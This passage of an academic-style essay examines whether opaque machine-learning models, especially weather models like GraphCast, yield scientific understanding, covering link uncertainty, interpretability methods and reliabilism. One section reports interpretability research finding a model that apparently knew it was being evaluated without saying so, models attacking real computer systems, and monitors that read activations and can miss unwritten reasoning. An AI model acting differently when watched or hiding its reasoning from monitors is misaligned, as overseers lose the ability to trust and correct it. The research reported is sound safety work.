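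Running a learned model and an ordinary simulation side by side seems more promising. Suppose all the models are equally accurate, and learned models' errors correlate at 0.8 with one another but at 0.3 with a simulation's. Ten learned models would then count as about 1.2 independent models, while one learned model and one simulation would count as about 1.5. These correlations are invented. WP-MIP's preliminary results don't include real ones, but its archive contains the forecasts needed to calculate them.

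The two kinds of model are not fully independent either. ECMWF produced ERA5 with an earlier version of the IFS, so a network trained on ERA5 may share some of the IFS's faults. If both start from ECMWF's estimate of today's weather, an error in that estimate will affect both forecasts. DWD's learned model and the IFS, each starting from its own center's estimate, would be more independent, although the two centers use many of the same observations.

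Because twenty climate simulations share equations, their agreement is a reason to credit those equations with the result. A neural network shares no equations with the IFS, so if both predict a storm on Friday, their agreement is evidence for the storm, much as two different kinds of thermometer can confirm a temperature. But it doesn't identify what in the network produced the forecast.

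## Whether opaque models give scientific understanding

A model can help forecast a storm without helping to explain it. A forecaster issuing a warning only needs to know that a storm is coming, but a meteorologist who studies storms also wants to know why this one formed and whether it would have formed over a cooler sea. In January 2020, a staff member of Foldit, an online protein-folding game, wrote that AlphaFold had improved people's ability to predict a protein's structure from its sequence but hadn't directly increased their understanding of how the two are related. The philosopher Florian Boge quotes this remark at the start of a paper on the gap between scientific success and human understanding.

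In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is meant to explain, is the main obstacle to understanding. She thinks a model's complexity and opacity matter much less. Many philosophers think instead that simple models give the most understanding, which would make a network with millions of weights a poor choice for anyone who wants an explanation.

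### Schelling's coins

Sullivan begins with Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. A coin stays if at least 30% of its neighbors are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. For example, a coin with eight neighbors stays if three are of its own kind (37.5%) and moves if only two are (25%). After enough moves the board is segregated, although the rule allows every coin to stay where its own kind is in the minority.

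Anyone can follow these steps, but at first the model gave only a how-possibly explanation. It showed that mild preferences could produce segregation without institutional racism. Explaining why a real city is segregated requires a how-actually explanation, which also needs evidence that residents have such preferences and move because of them. About twenty years later, W. A. V. Clark tested the model against real populations and found limited support. If institutional racism had turned out to cause all real segregation, the model would have explained none of it, even if people fully understood how the model worked.

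Knowing more about the program would not have helped either. Sullivan compares the case with a climate program that calculates a factorial, such as 7!. The program can multiply 7 by 6!, which it works out the same way, or keep a running product of 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on. Both methods give 5,040, and a climate scientist doesn't need to know which one the programmer chose. But Sullivan thinks people could explain very little with a program if they knew only its inputs and outputs. She considers neural networks less opaque than that, because developers know how they trained the network and can check roughly which parts of an image influence its answer.

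### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque but which differ in the evidence for their links.

The model with the strongest link to its target is a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Its developers reported in 2017 that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to melanoma, and they use appearance to decide which moles to biopsy. Sullivan concludes that the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. It is unreliable on other skin tones because it was trained mostly on white skin, but she regards this as a limit on its scope, which is common for medical models.

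Deep Patient, a network that predicts disease from medical records, is an intermediate case. Its developers trained it on more than 700,000 patients and tested it on 76,214, covering 78 conditions from severe diabetes to schizophrenia. The network raised predictive accuracy by 15%, but it had trouble with diabetes without complications, which should have been easy to predict. The developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence about a patient's health. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. It therefore provides hypotheses about disease that researchers would still have to test.

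The example with the weakest link between model and phenomenon is a network that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained to tell gay people from straight people by their faces. The photographs came from dating sites and showed only white Americans. Given five photographs of each of two people, one gay and one straight, the network identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for the theory that hormone exposure before birth influences both sexual orientation and the shape of the face.

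They acknowledged that the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb. Sullivan adds that people who are openly gay on a dating site may not represent all gay people, and that other research counts against the hormone theory. The network's accuracy was not a severe test of the theory in Parker's sense, because grooming could have produced high accuracy even if the theory were false.

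### Whether the model matters too

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept that the link between a model and its target matters, but deny that opacity is harmless. Sullivan's three networks were equally opaque and differed in how well they were linked to their targets, so comparing them can show that the link matters but not that opacity is harmless.

They also reject the comparison with factorials. A programmer can check any factorial program against a one-line rule, but nobody can write down such a rule for recognizing handwritten digits. Even if each image were only 28 by 28 black or white pixels, there would be $2^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{236}$, and people have labeled only a tiny fraction of them. Schelling chose his model's rules and could reason about them, whereas a network's rules are set by training.

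Räz and Beisbart's main argument is that nobody fully knows why networks predict well. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels on training images and found that networks could still learn them, which was possible only by memorizing. The same kinds of network did well on new images when trained on the correct labels, and existing theory couldn't explain the difference. Räz and Beisbart conclude that a network may predict well for the wrong reasons. In a well-known case, a model for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals had given those patients more intensive care, so sending them home based on the model's prediction would have been dangerous.

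Sullivan could reply that the pneumonia model had a bad link, which is consistent with her view. Räz and Beisbart answer that people often can't assess the link without understanding the model better. This seems right, and it weakens her best case. Dermatologists know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, but this doesn't establish that a particular network uses the mole. Doctors often place a ruler beside a mole that worries them, so a network could learn to detect rulers instead.

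Räz and Beisbart allow that networks provide some understanding. Knowing that two things go together in a field is a weak form of understanding, and networks are good at finding such connections. The dispute is about explanations, and they question even Sullivan's claim that Deep Patient gives a how-possibly explanation. The network shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records, but unlike Schelling's model of segregation, it doesn't give a possible cause.

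Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, agrees that Sullivan overstates how much learned models explain. On Jensen's account, what people lack is knowledge of the causal mechanism behind the relationships a network has found, which she calls mechanism uncertainty. She classes learned models as phenomenological models, which are grounded in observation but leave the mechanism unknown. An older example of such a model is Johannes Rydberg's 1888 formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits:

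$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = R\left(\frac{1}{n_1^2}-\frac{1}{n_2^2}\right)$$

Here $R$ is a constant, about 0.011 per nanometer, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are whole numbers. With $n_1 = 2$ and $n_2 = 3$, the formula gives hydrogen's red line at about 656 nanometers. Although the formula was completely transparent, nobody could explain why it worked until Niels Bohr proposed a model of the atom in 1913. This supports part of Sullivan's view. People who could read a network as easily as Rydberg's formula might still not know why its predictions were right.

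### How a network learned and what it learned

Boge distinguishes two dimensions of a network's opacity. People may not know how training produced the network's behavior, and they may not know what the network learned about the data. Stein and Raidl draw a similar distinction.

Boge argues that the two dimensions are independent because researchers can study one without the other. For example, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby measured how much information each layer of a network kept about its input and about the right answer throughout training. They used arbitrary patterns of dots, so their results concerned only how the network learned.

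In 2018 Spencer Chang and colleagues found out what information neural networks relied on without examining the networks' internal weights. They trained the networks to pick out simulated particle collisions that had produced a hypothetical new particle. They then weighted the collisions to make every value of the particle's mass equally common, so that mass no longer helped to identify it. For one version of the particle, the network did no better than guessing after this change. For another, it still did somewhat better than guessing until they also removed the information in a quantity related to the angles at which the products flew out.

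Boge thinks that not knowing what a model has learned is the more serious obstacle to understanding. On his view, simulations don't have this problem, because a simulation's algorithm contains everything that determines how the starting values affect the result. This is mostly fair, though Doboszewski and Elder consider some black-hole simulations opaque in a similar way.

The collision study also worked because physicists already knew which quantities to remove. If a network found a new kind of event in real data, it might have relied on a quantity that nobody had a name for. Sullivan's link evidence would then be hard to collect, since researchers wouldn't know what to look for.

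### Climate models and degrees of understanding

Climate scientists usually have plenty of background theory. Benedikt Knüsel's thesis, *Epistemological Issues in Data-Driven Modeling in Climate Research*, points out that most philosophical work on machine learning has considered fields with much less. Learned climate models should therefore be among the better cases for Sullivan's view.

In *Understanding Climate Change with Statistical Downscaling and Machine Learning*, Jebeile, Lam and Räz (2020) compare a learned model with ordinary statistics. They judge understanding by five criteria: whether scientists can roughly anticipate how the model will respond to a change, whether it captures the physical processes, whether its output matches observations, whether that output is physically consistent, and whether people know where the model stops being valid.

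Their ordinary case is a set of climate projections for Switzerland, published in 2018, that correct simulated temperatures with a method called quantile mapping. If a simulation exceeds 20 °C at some station on one day in ten, while the real thermometer exceeded 23 °C on one day in ten, the method turns a simulated 20 °C into 23 °C, whether the simulated day is in 1990 or 2080. Climate scientists fitted these corrections to records from 85 stations between 1981 and 2010, and have to assume that they will still hold in a warmer climate. The method also tends to exaggerate temperature changes along the Alpine ridge and reduce them in the valleys, and there is no straightforward physical explanation for this.

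The machine learning example is a climate model in which neural networks replaced 8,129 small cloud simulations and made the model ten times faster. The networks were trained on one simulated year of a planet covered by ocean, so they might fail over land, and they did not conserve energy or moisture. Jebeile and colleagues conclude that both methods fall on the same continuum and that machine learning is not necessarily a radical departure. This seems right, but the two methods could still be far apart on it. A climate scientist can plot the correction for one Swiss station as a single curve and see what it does on a hot day.

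They also disagree with Sullivan's claim that people can use a network to understand the climate without understanding the network itself any better. If small changes to the input caused large changes in the output, a scientist would need to know whether this sensitivity was a property of the climate or an artifact of the network.

Knüsel and Baumberger (2020), in *Understanding climate phenomena with data-driven models*, are more hopeful. They ask how accurately and how deeply a model represents a phenomenon, and how well people can grasp the model. Using a case from atmospheric research, they argue that it is a false dilemma to call learned models either unnecessary for understanding or inadequate for it. A learned model can help if scientists can argue from its agreement with background knowledge to its accuracy, and can simplify it enough to grasp it. Both conditions are demanding. Kawamleh's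 objection to learned cloud parameterizations was in effect that agreement in output isn't enough to meet the first condition.

### Sullivan's later work

Sullivan has since moved further from the idea that a useful model must resemble its target. In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022), she argues that values other than the pursuit of knowledge partly determine how serious a problem opacity is. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, she still treats machine learning as a kind of scientific modeling that can lead to understanding, while noting that data, rather than theories or hypotheses, drive it.

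Oh and Jin (2026) report in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that by 2024 Sullivan was arguing against what she calls the ML representation hypothesis. Learned models often rely on relationships quite unlike the causal ones in the world. Sullivan thinks they can still be useful if scientists can justify translating facts about the model into claims about the phenomenon. Oh and Jin observe that this justification then comes from outside the model.

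Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues instead that a network can itself understand a system if it contains an adequate internal model of real regularities, has a stable connection to the system and predicts reliably. He argues that many current networks meet this standard but fall short of scientific understanding, partly because their internal symbols don't correspond to the parts of the system. Even if he is right, this mismatch would make it hard for a scientist to learn the explanation from the network.

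### Two models that always agree

Oh and Jin wrote about scientists who train a network to approximate a true relationship in nature, use another method to explain the network, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the world. The network is reliable if its outputs match those of the true relationship, and the explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the network. Neither standard requires the network to work the way the phenomenon does.

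One of their examples is another case of networks that learned from marks on medical images, this time the left and right markers on chest X-rays used to detect COVID-19. Researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals. The explanations were faithful, but people needed to know about radiology to tell an irrelevant marker from a relevant sign such as a cloudy lung.

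Testing a network in new hospitals exposes only the shortcuts that fail there. Suppose sick patients everywhere lie on the table in a slightly different position from healthy ones. A network that uses position and a network that uses the lungs would then make identical predictions in every available test. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing them on a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, but they would have to arrange that case deliberately or find a ward where everyone is positioned the same way. To do either, they would already need to know what might be misleading the network.

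The last case removes shortcuts altogether. Oh and Jin imagine two models that agree with the phenomenon on every possible input but have different internal structures:

$$h_1(x)=h_2(x)=f(x)\ \text{for every } x, \qquad E(h_1)\neq E(h_2)$$

Workers pile logs with $n$ in the bottom row and one fewer in each row above, up to a single log. One program counts the logs by adding the rows, so for $n=4$ it calculates $4+3+2+1=10$. Another calculates $n(n+1)/2$, which is also 10. Both are right for every such pile, and a faithful explanation of either would describe its arithmetic correctly. But only the first program's steps correspond to how the workers built the pile. Someone who didn't know how it was built couldn't learn that from the programs' perfect scores and faithful explanations.

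Oh and Jin conclude that the two standards can't justify a claim about structure even when the claim is true, because a model would meet them equally well if the claim were false. This is too strict as a general rule, since good evidence is often compatible with a false conclusion. The argument is more convincing for neural networks, because many different networks can fit the same data and there is usually no reason to think a particular one matches nature.

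The argument is also weaker where people can observe the intermediate steps. Pangu-Weather predicts the whole atmosphere at regular intervals, and Hakim and Masanam checked hour by hour how the wind turned around a new low. Each intermediate state that a model gets right rules out some structures it might have had, although what happens within a single step remains unknown.

### Whether theory protects simulations

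Oh and Jin don't discuss simulations, but climate simulations that match past warming and disagree about the future raise a similar problem. Suppose two of them calculate warming as a sensitivity multiplied by the net heating, which is the heating from greenhouse gases minus the cooling from particles of pollution. Both put past greenhouse heating at 2.5 watts per square meter. One has a pollution cooling of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.5, while the other has a cooling of 1.5 and a sensitivity of 1:

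$$0.5\times(2.5-0.5)=1\ ^\circ\text{C}, \qquad 1\times(2.5-1.5)=1\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

The two simulations match the same past warming for different reasons. If greenhouse heating rises to 5 and the pollution disappears, one predicts 2.5 °C of warming and the other 5 °C. The record of past warming can't show which structure is right, even though both simulations use physical quantities throughout.

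Theory helps because scientists can check the cooling caused by pollution independently of the simulation, as they can check a viscosity. They can use satellites to study how much sunlight the pollution reflects, and reject a simulation that gets the cooling wrong.

Oh and Jin consider a related reply, that developers could build known causes into a network so that a faithful explanation of it would describe the real structure. They answer that the developers would have supplied that structure themselves. Developers of simulations also supply the structure, but this is hardly a criticism of simulations. Physicists had strong evidence for the conservation of energy, for example, before anyone wrote it into a weather simulation.

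Built-in structure also constrains a model only down to a certain level of detail. A network forced to pass through the right causes can still calculate each step differently from the system it models. Likewise, the IFS weather model converts its variables into waves and back, but no meteorologist infers that the atmosphere does the same. Theory therefore blocks the argument only at the level of detail for which the theory has independent evidence.

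### When outside evidence is enough

For a learned model, outside evidence can play the same role if it shows that a feature matters in the phenomenon and that the network uses that feature rather than something that usually accompanies it. In the skin example, pathologists could examine tissue to check whether irregular borders are associated with malignant growth. Developers could then alter the borders in photographs, without changing the rulers or lighting, and check whether the network's answers changed. If both tests supported the border's role, a doctor could reasonably cite the border to explain why the network had flagged a mole.

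Sullivan considers the worry that the evidence would then provide the whole explanation, leaving nothing for the model to explain. She replies that Schelling's model still helped explain segregation after Clark had tested it, because it showed how the preferences produced the pattern. A network contributes less in this way if nobody can follow how it gets from the border to the diagnosis, but it may have led doctors to notice a border pattern they had overlooked.

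Such evidence supports a claim about one feature, in moles like those the researchers studied. They would have to repeat the work for each new feature and for skin tones missing from the photographs. Newton's law of viscosity, by contrast, applies even to ship hulls that nobody has built yet.

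## Interpretability research as a substitute for theory

A developer who alters a mole's border in a photograph can learn whether the border affects a network's output, but not which part of the network responds to it. Climate modelers can often find which part of a simulation is responsible for a result. CESM2, a leading American climate simulation, had an unusually high climate sensitivity, meaning that it predicted a lot of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The standard comparison runs did not expose a fault. In 2021 Jiang Zhu and colleagues used CESM2 to simulate the coldest part of the last ice age, and the simulated climate became unstable, which had not happened with the previous version. When modelers restored the previous version's formulas for how cloud droplets and ice crystals form and grow, the simulation behaved as expected. They then found and corrected wrong values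 for the concentrations of cloud particles.

*Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that climate simulations earned trust partly through diagnoses like this one. It distinguishes three grades of understanding. Instrumental understanding is knowing how well a model performs, such as its error rate on a test. Statistical understanding is knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs. Component-level understanding is being able to trace a success or failure to a particular part of the model, as modelers did with CESM2's cloud formulas.

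The parts of a climate simulation are only partly separate, however, which Lenhard and Winsberg called fuzzy modularity. If new cloud formulas let more sunlight reach the sea, more water evaporates and the clouds change again, so modelers can't work out each part's effect separately and add up the results. Swapping the cloud formulas in CESM2 showed that they mattered, but a swap can't prove that one part is the only cause of a problem.

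### Explanations from outside the network

Most methods that climate scientists use to explain neural networks provide only statistical understanding. Scientists apply these post hoc methods after training to attribute an output to parts of the input. A saliency map, for example, shows how much a slight change in each input would change the output. SHAP introduces the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one adds.

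Two such methods can disagree even about a simple model. Suppose a network has learned that rainfall is moisture times upward motion, $r = m \times a$, and that today $m = 10$ and $a = 1$. A small change in $a$ affects the rainfall ten times as much as an equal change in $m$, so a saliency map scores upward motion ten times as high as moisture. SHAP, with a baseline of zero for both inputs, changes them to today's values one at a time and averages each input's contribution over the two possible orders. The first input changed adds nothing and the second adds 10, so each gets 5. Both results are correct, because saliency measures the effect of a small change from today's conditions, while SHAP compares today with a day that had no moisture or upward motion.

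O'Loughlin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. In 86% of the responses about resolving a disagreement in the study's online survey, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

These disagreements are hard to settle because researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare with. Schuster and Boge point out that the most faithful explanation would be a complete description of the network, which is too complex for anyone to understand. A usable explanation has to leave something out. They propose that a method's agreement with other methods should count as evidence only if the method gives consistent explanations of related cases. This would rule out some bad methods, but not those that are consistently wrong.

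### Parts that developers designed

O'Loughlin and colleagues think component-level understanding is possible for learned models too. One of their examples compares three networks that replace a climate model's treatment of convection. The first had no physical constraints, the second was penalized in training for violating conservation laws, and the third had layers that enforced those laws exactly. The unconstrained network was the most accurate in the climate it was trained on, but the other two were more accurate in a climate 4 kelvin warmer. The enforcing layers weren't necessary for this improvement, since the second network didn't have them. Their advantage is that modelers know exactly what makes the third network conserve energy.

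Another example is FourCastNet, whose forecasts became unstable within about ten days. It used Fourier transforms, which describe a pattern as a sum of waves. On a flat map of the world, the ordinary transform treats the top and bottom edges as joined, which puts the North Pole next to the South Pole. In 2023 Boris Bonev and colleagues replaced these waves with spherical harmonics, which fit a globe, and the new version ran stably for up to a year.

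In both examples the developers had designed the part, and they could reason about it from physics or geometry without examining the weights. It is harder to find parts that a network developed in training. In 2018, David Bau and colleagues identified groups of neurons that produced trees in a network that generates pictures. When they switched those neurons off, the trees disappeared while the rest of the picture stayed much the same.

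### Taking a trained network apart

Mechanistic interpretability applies this approach to networks in general. Researchers first run the network on many inputs and record its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They then look for features, combinations of neurons that each stand for one thing, because single neurons are often hard to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

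The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of features and describes each set of activations with only a few of them:

$$\mathbf{v} \approx \alpha_1\mathbf{w}_1 + \alpha_2\mathbf{w}_2 + \dots + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the list of activations, each $\mathbf{w}$ is a feature, each $\alpha$ is how active that feature is, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Most of the $\alpha$s must be zero. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and the features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations could be 3 of the first feature plus 4 of the second, or 5 of the third alone. Training a sparse autoencoder favors the third alone, because it uses only one feature. This assumes that the network represents few features at a time, and it would give the wrong answer if the network had represented the first two together.

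The third step is to trace how features combine to produce the output. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this completely in 2023 for a small network that added numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It had learned to turn each number into an angle and combine the angles with a formula from trigonometry:

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$$

The last step is to intervene by changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The network's answers became much worse when Nanda and colleagues removed the waves their explanation relied on, but not when they removed other waves.

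### A cyclone feature in GraphCast

Researchers have not yet applied these methods widely to weather models, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026). MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied them to GraphCast. Its main part has 16 layers, each with 40,962 nodes spread over the globe, and each node holds 512 numbers. They ran the model on 40 years of ERA5 data and trained sparse autoencoders on the eighth layer's activations. The autoencoder they used to study cyclones had 4,096 features, with at most 32 active at any node.

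Some features followed the day or the seasons. Two others seemed to follow Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives as input nor predicts. The match is weak evidence that GraphCast had learned about ice. MacMillan and Ouellette repeated the analysis on a GraphCast with random weights and again found daily and seasonal cycles, which must have come from the weather data. Sea ice is also seasonal, so a feature that tracks something else that changes with the polar seasons could look much the same. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge having shown only a correlation.

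Their result for tropical cyclones is stronger. They compared each feature with maps from 2019 to 2021 on which people had marked cyclones, and found that feature 3243 matched best. Its F1 score was 0.48, where

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of flagged nodes that were in a cyclone, and $R$ is the share of cyclone nodes that the feature flagged. A feature would get this score if it flagged 60% of the cyclone nodes and 40% of its flags were correct. That is far from perfect, but only about one node in 10,000 was in a cyclone, and the best single neuron scored 0.01.

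The feature might still have been superficial, responding to any strongly rotating air. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore intervened in forecasts of Hurricane Ida that started in August 2021, as the storm began to strengthen rapidly. At each of the 40 steps in a ten-day forecast, they multiplied the feature's activity by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and left the other features alone. Larger factors gave stronger winds and lower pressure, and smaller ones gave a weaker storm. The storm's path stayed roughly the same, and it still died out over land. With a factor of 1.5, however, the storm grew out of control in a way that no real storm could. The other cyclones they tested responded similarly.

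They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed physical laws. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward force from the pressure difference roughly balances two outward forces, one from the air's circular motion and one from the Earth's rotation:

$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + fv$$

$Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ is the distance from the eye, $v$ is the speed of the wind around the eye, $g$ is gravity and $f$ depends on latitude. At Ida's latitude, 50 kilometers from the eye, raising the wind by 20%, from 50 to 60 meters per second, requires a pressure surface about 42% steeper. An intervention that made everything 20% stronger would break this balance. For moderate factors, GraphCast's altered storms stayed close to this balance.

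This is good evidence that feature 3243 affects the strength of the storms GraphCast forecasts, but weaker evidence that the feature encodes the physics of a hurricane. The altered activations passed through eight more layers, and MacMillan and Ouellette mention that these layers may have repaired the change, as later layers can in language models. In that case GraphCast might produce balanced winds after almost any moderate change. Researchers could test this by making an equally large change in an arbitrary direction. To explain how GraphCast forecasts a hurricane, they would also have to trace how earlier layers produce the feature and how later ones use it.

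### From a mechanism to an untried case

Even if researchers traced the whole process, to trust GraphCast's forecast of a storm stronger than any on record they would also need reason to think that real storms strengthen by a similar process and that GraphCast would still use the same process for such a storm.

The first of these reasons has to come from theory or observation. Researchers might find that GraphCast strengthens a storm when warm water supplies it with moist air, which meteorologists would recognize as a real cause. Or they might find that it strengthens storms in the Gulf of Mexico in late August because storms there usually do strengthen. Both processes could have produced a good forecast for Ida, but only the first gives much reason to trust a forecast over a warmer sea. Interpretability could reveal which process GraphCast uses, even if its forecasts could not, but people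 would still need a theory of hurricanes to know which process is better. Similarly, researchers can be confident that the method of addition in Nanda's clock is correct because mathematicians had already proved the formula.

Interpretability can also suggest things people didn't know. Elana Simon and James Zou used a sparse autoencoder on a protein model and found features that matched known binding sites and other biological structures. They also used features to identify annotations missing from protein databases. Biologists can check the suggested annotations against the proteins themselves, so they don't have to trust the model.

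Showing that a network will keep using the same process is harder. A simulation applies its equations at every step because the program contains them. A network's cyclone feature might grow with storm strength across the training data and then level off. Moderate changes to the feature had given realistic storms, but a factor of 1.5 did not, which is a small warning. The test was harsh, because MacMillan and Ouellette increased the feature at every step, and a real storm would not change one feature on its own. A better test might use the versions of FourCastNet that Sun and colleagues trained without strong cyclones. If the cyclone features in these versions leveled off below Category 5, researchers could check other models for the same leveling off before a record storm arrived.

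### Incomplete and unstable features

A sparse autoencoder describes a network only approximately. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations in a language model with the best autoencoders' approximations usually made the model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. MacMillan and Ouellette avoided this problem by adding back what the autoencoder had missed before GraphCast continued its computation. This is reasonable when testing one feature, but the forecasts still depended on activity that none of the features described. Information in GraphCast also travels along 327,660 connections between nodes, which they did not analyze.

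Better autoencoders may leave less out. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) presents one for weather models that learns a separate response curve for each feature, so it no longer assumes that all features respond in the same simple way.

The features can also depend on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same part of a language model with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. In one large test, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Autoencoders that allow a fixed number of active features, the kind used on GraphCast, were less consistent than an older type. A more recent paper, cited in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026), is titled *Unstable features, reproducible subspaces*, which suggests that different runs may find the same general region of a network's activity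 but divide it differently.

If another run failed to find feature 3243, the experiment on Hurricane Ida would still show that changing this combination of neurons changes the forecast storm. But it would be harder to claim that the combination is a natural part of GraphCast in the way that the cloud scheme is part of CESM2. A retrained GraphCast might forecast storms just as well by a different process, so researchers would have to repeat the analysis for each new version.

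Some researchers blame the decomposition for these difficulties. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people can understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early image classifier were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design. The GraphCast results don't fit this view well, because no single neuron identified cyclones, though GraphCast's neurons may have clear meanings that a test for cyclones would miss.

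### Anthropic's change of priorities

Some of the largest interpretability teams have become less ambitious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track and that it had "a real chance of success". But that December, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering toward solving practical problems directly.

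Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. Another is that Anthropic needs to investigate unwanted behavior, including attacks by its models on real computer systems.

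Anthropic researchers have also developed a way to translate a language model's internal activity into text, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method uses two copies of the model. The first learns to turn a set of activations into a written description, and the second learns to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, because an accurate one suggests that the description contained the right information.

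A description can produce a good reconstruction without being literally true. Training doesn't directly reward clear or faithful descriptions, so the two copies could develop a code in which phrases don't have their usual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked important findings by other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model apparently believed it was being evaluated but did not write this down.

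Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. Such a monitor can be useful without a full account of the network, because its developers can measure how often it catches known kinds of misbehavior. They then have a track record but no theory, and the record may not hold for new kinds of misbehavior. By O'Loughlin and colleagues' standards, a monitor that reads activations but can't trace how they lead to an action doesn't provide component-level understanding.

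### Learning equations from weather data

GraphCast can't write, so developers would need a separate language model to describe its activity in words. Meteorologists who want an explanation of the weather could instead use a learning method that produces equations. In 2025 Eos, a science news magazine, reported on a method of this kind called WSINDy. In general, such methods start with a list of possible terms and look for a short combination that fits the data:

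$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = c_1 F_1 + c_2 F_2 + \dots + c_n F_n$$

Here $u$ might be wind speed, each $F$ is a candidate term such as the effect of a pressure difference, and most of the coefficients $c$ end up as zero. A physicist can read the remaining terms and compare them with known laws. Minor and colleagues found that WSINDy recovered the correct equations from simulated data and identified known atmospheric equations from global weather data. The method still needs work on realistic models of wind.

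A physics-based model helped to produce the global data, as with ERA5, so WSINDy may partly have recovered equations that meteorologists had built into that model. Recovering the same equations from raw observations would be a more severe test.

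## Trusting a reliable process without seeing inside it

Interpretability researchers try to earn trust in a network by finding out how it works, but people trust many things without knowing how they work. Someone who sees a bus coming is justified in believing it, even if they know nothing about the retina. Process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, explains this by holding that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the person can show that it does. One of Goldman's examples is an espresso machine. If today's good cup came from a reliable machine rather than a lucky run of an unreliable one, tomorrow's cup is likely to be good too.

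In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied this idea to simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. A scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time, even though nobody could follow all its steps. Unlike Goldman, they also require the scientist to have reasons to think the methods behind the simulation are reliable. Schelling's model of segregation, for example, starts from a random arrangement of coins, so its results depend on a sound random-number generator. Checking the generator requires further methods, which need support too, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain ends.

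They name four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. They consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge, since experts can be idiosyncratic. But in climate science, where data are scarce, they give expert knowledge more weight than validation.

One of their examples is Marco Ajelli and colleagues' comparison of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One simulation represented individual people, and the other divided the population into areas connected by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, which is a robustness result. The share of people infected was 5% to 10% higher in the second simulation. The modelers expected a gap of about this size because that simulation assumed that people within each area mix evenly. Someone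 without that expert knowledge might have mistaken the gap for a fault.

### Indicators for machine learning

Durán's *Beyond transparency* extends the account to machine learning and replaces the four sources with three types of "reliability indicator". The first is technical performance, which includes error rates, benchmarks and the handling of data. The second is scientific practice, meaning how well developers build expertise and established concepts into the model. The third is social and includes debate, replication and trials. No indicator guarantees reliability, and Durán gives no general rule for weighing them when they conflict.

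Durán's main example of good performance without the other two is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang presented in 2016. They trained it on about 1,850 ID photos to distinguish people wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. Its area under the curve was 0.954, which means that, given one random photo from each group, it would rank the two correctly about 95% of the time. Durán describes this as classifying 95% of faces correctly, which is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorized the photos.

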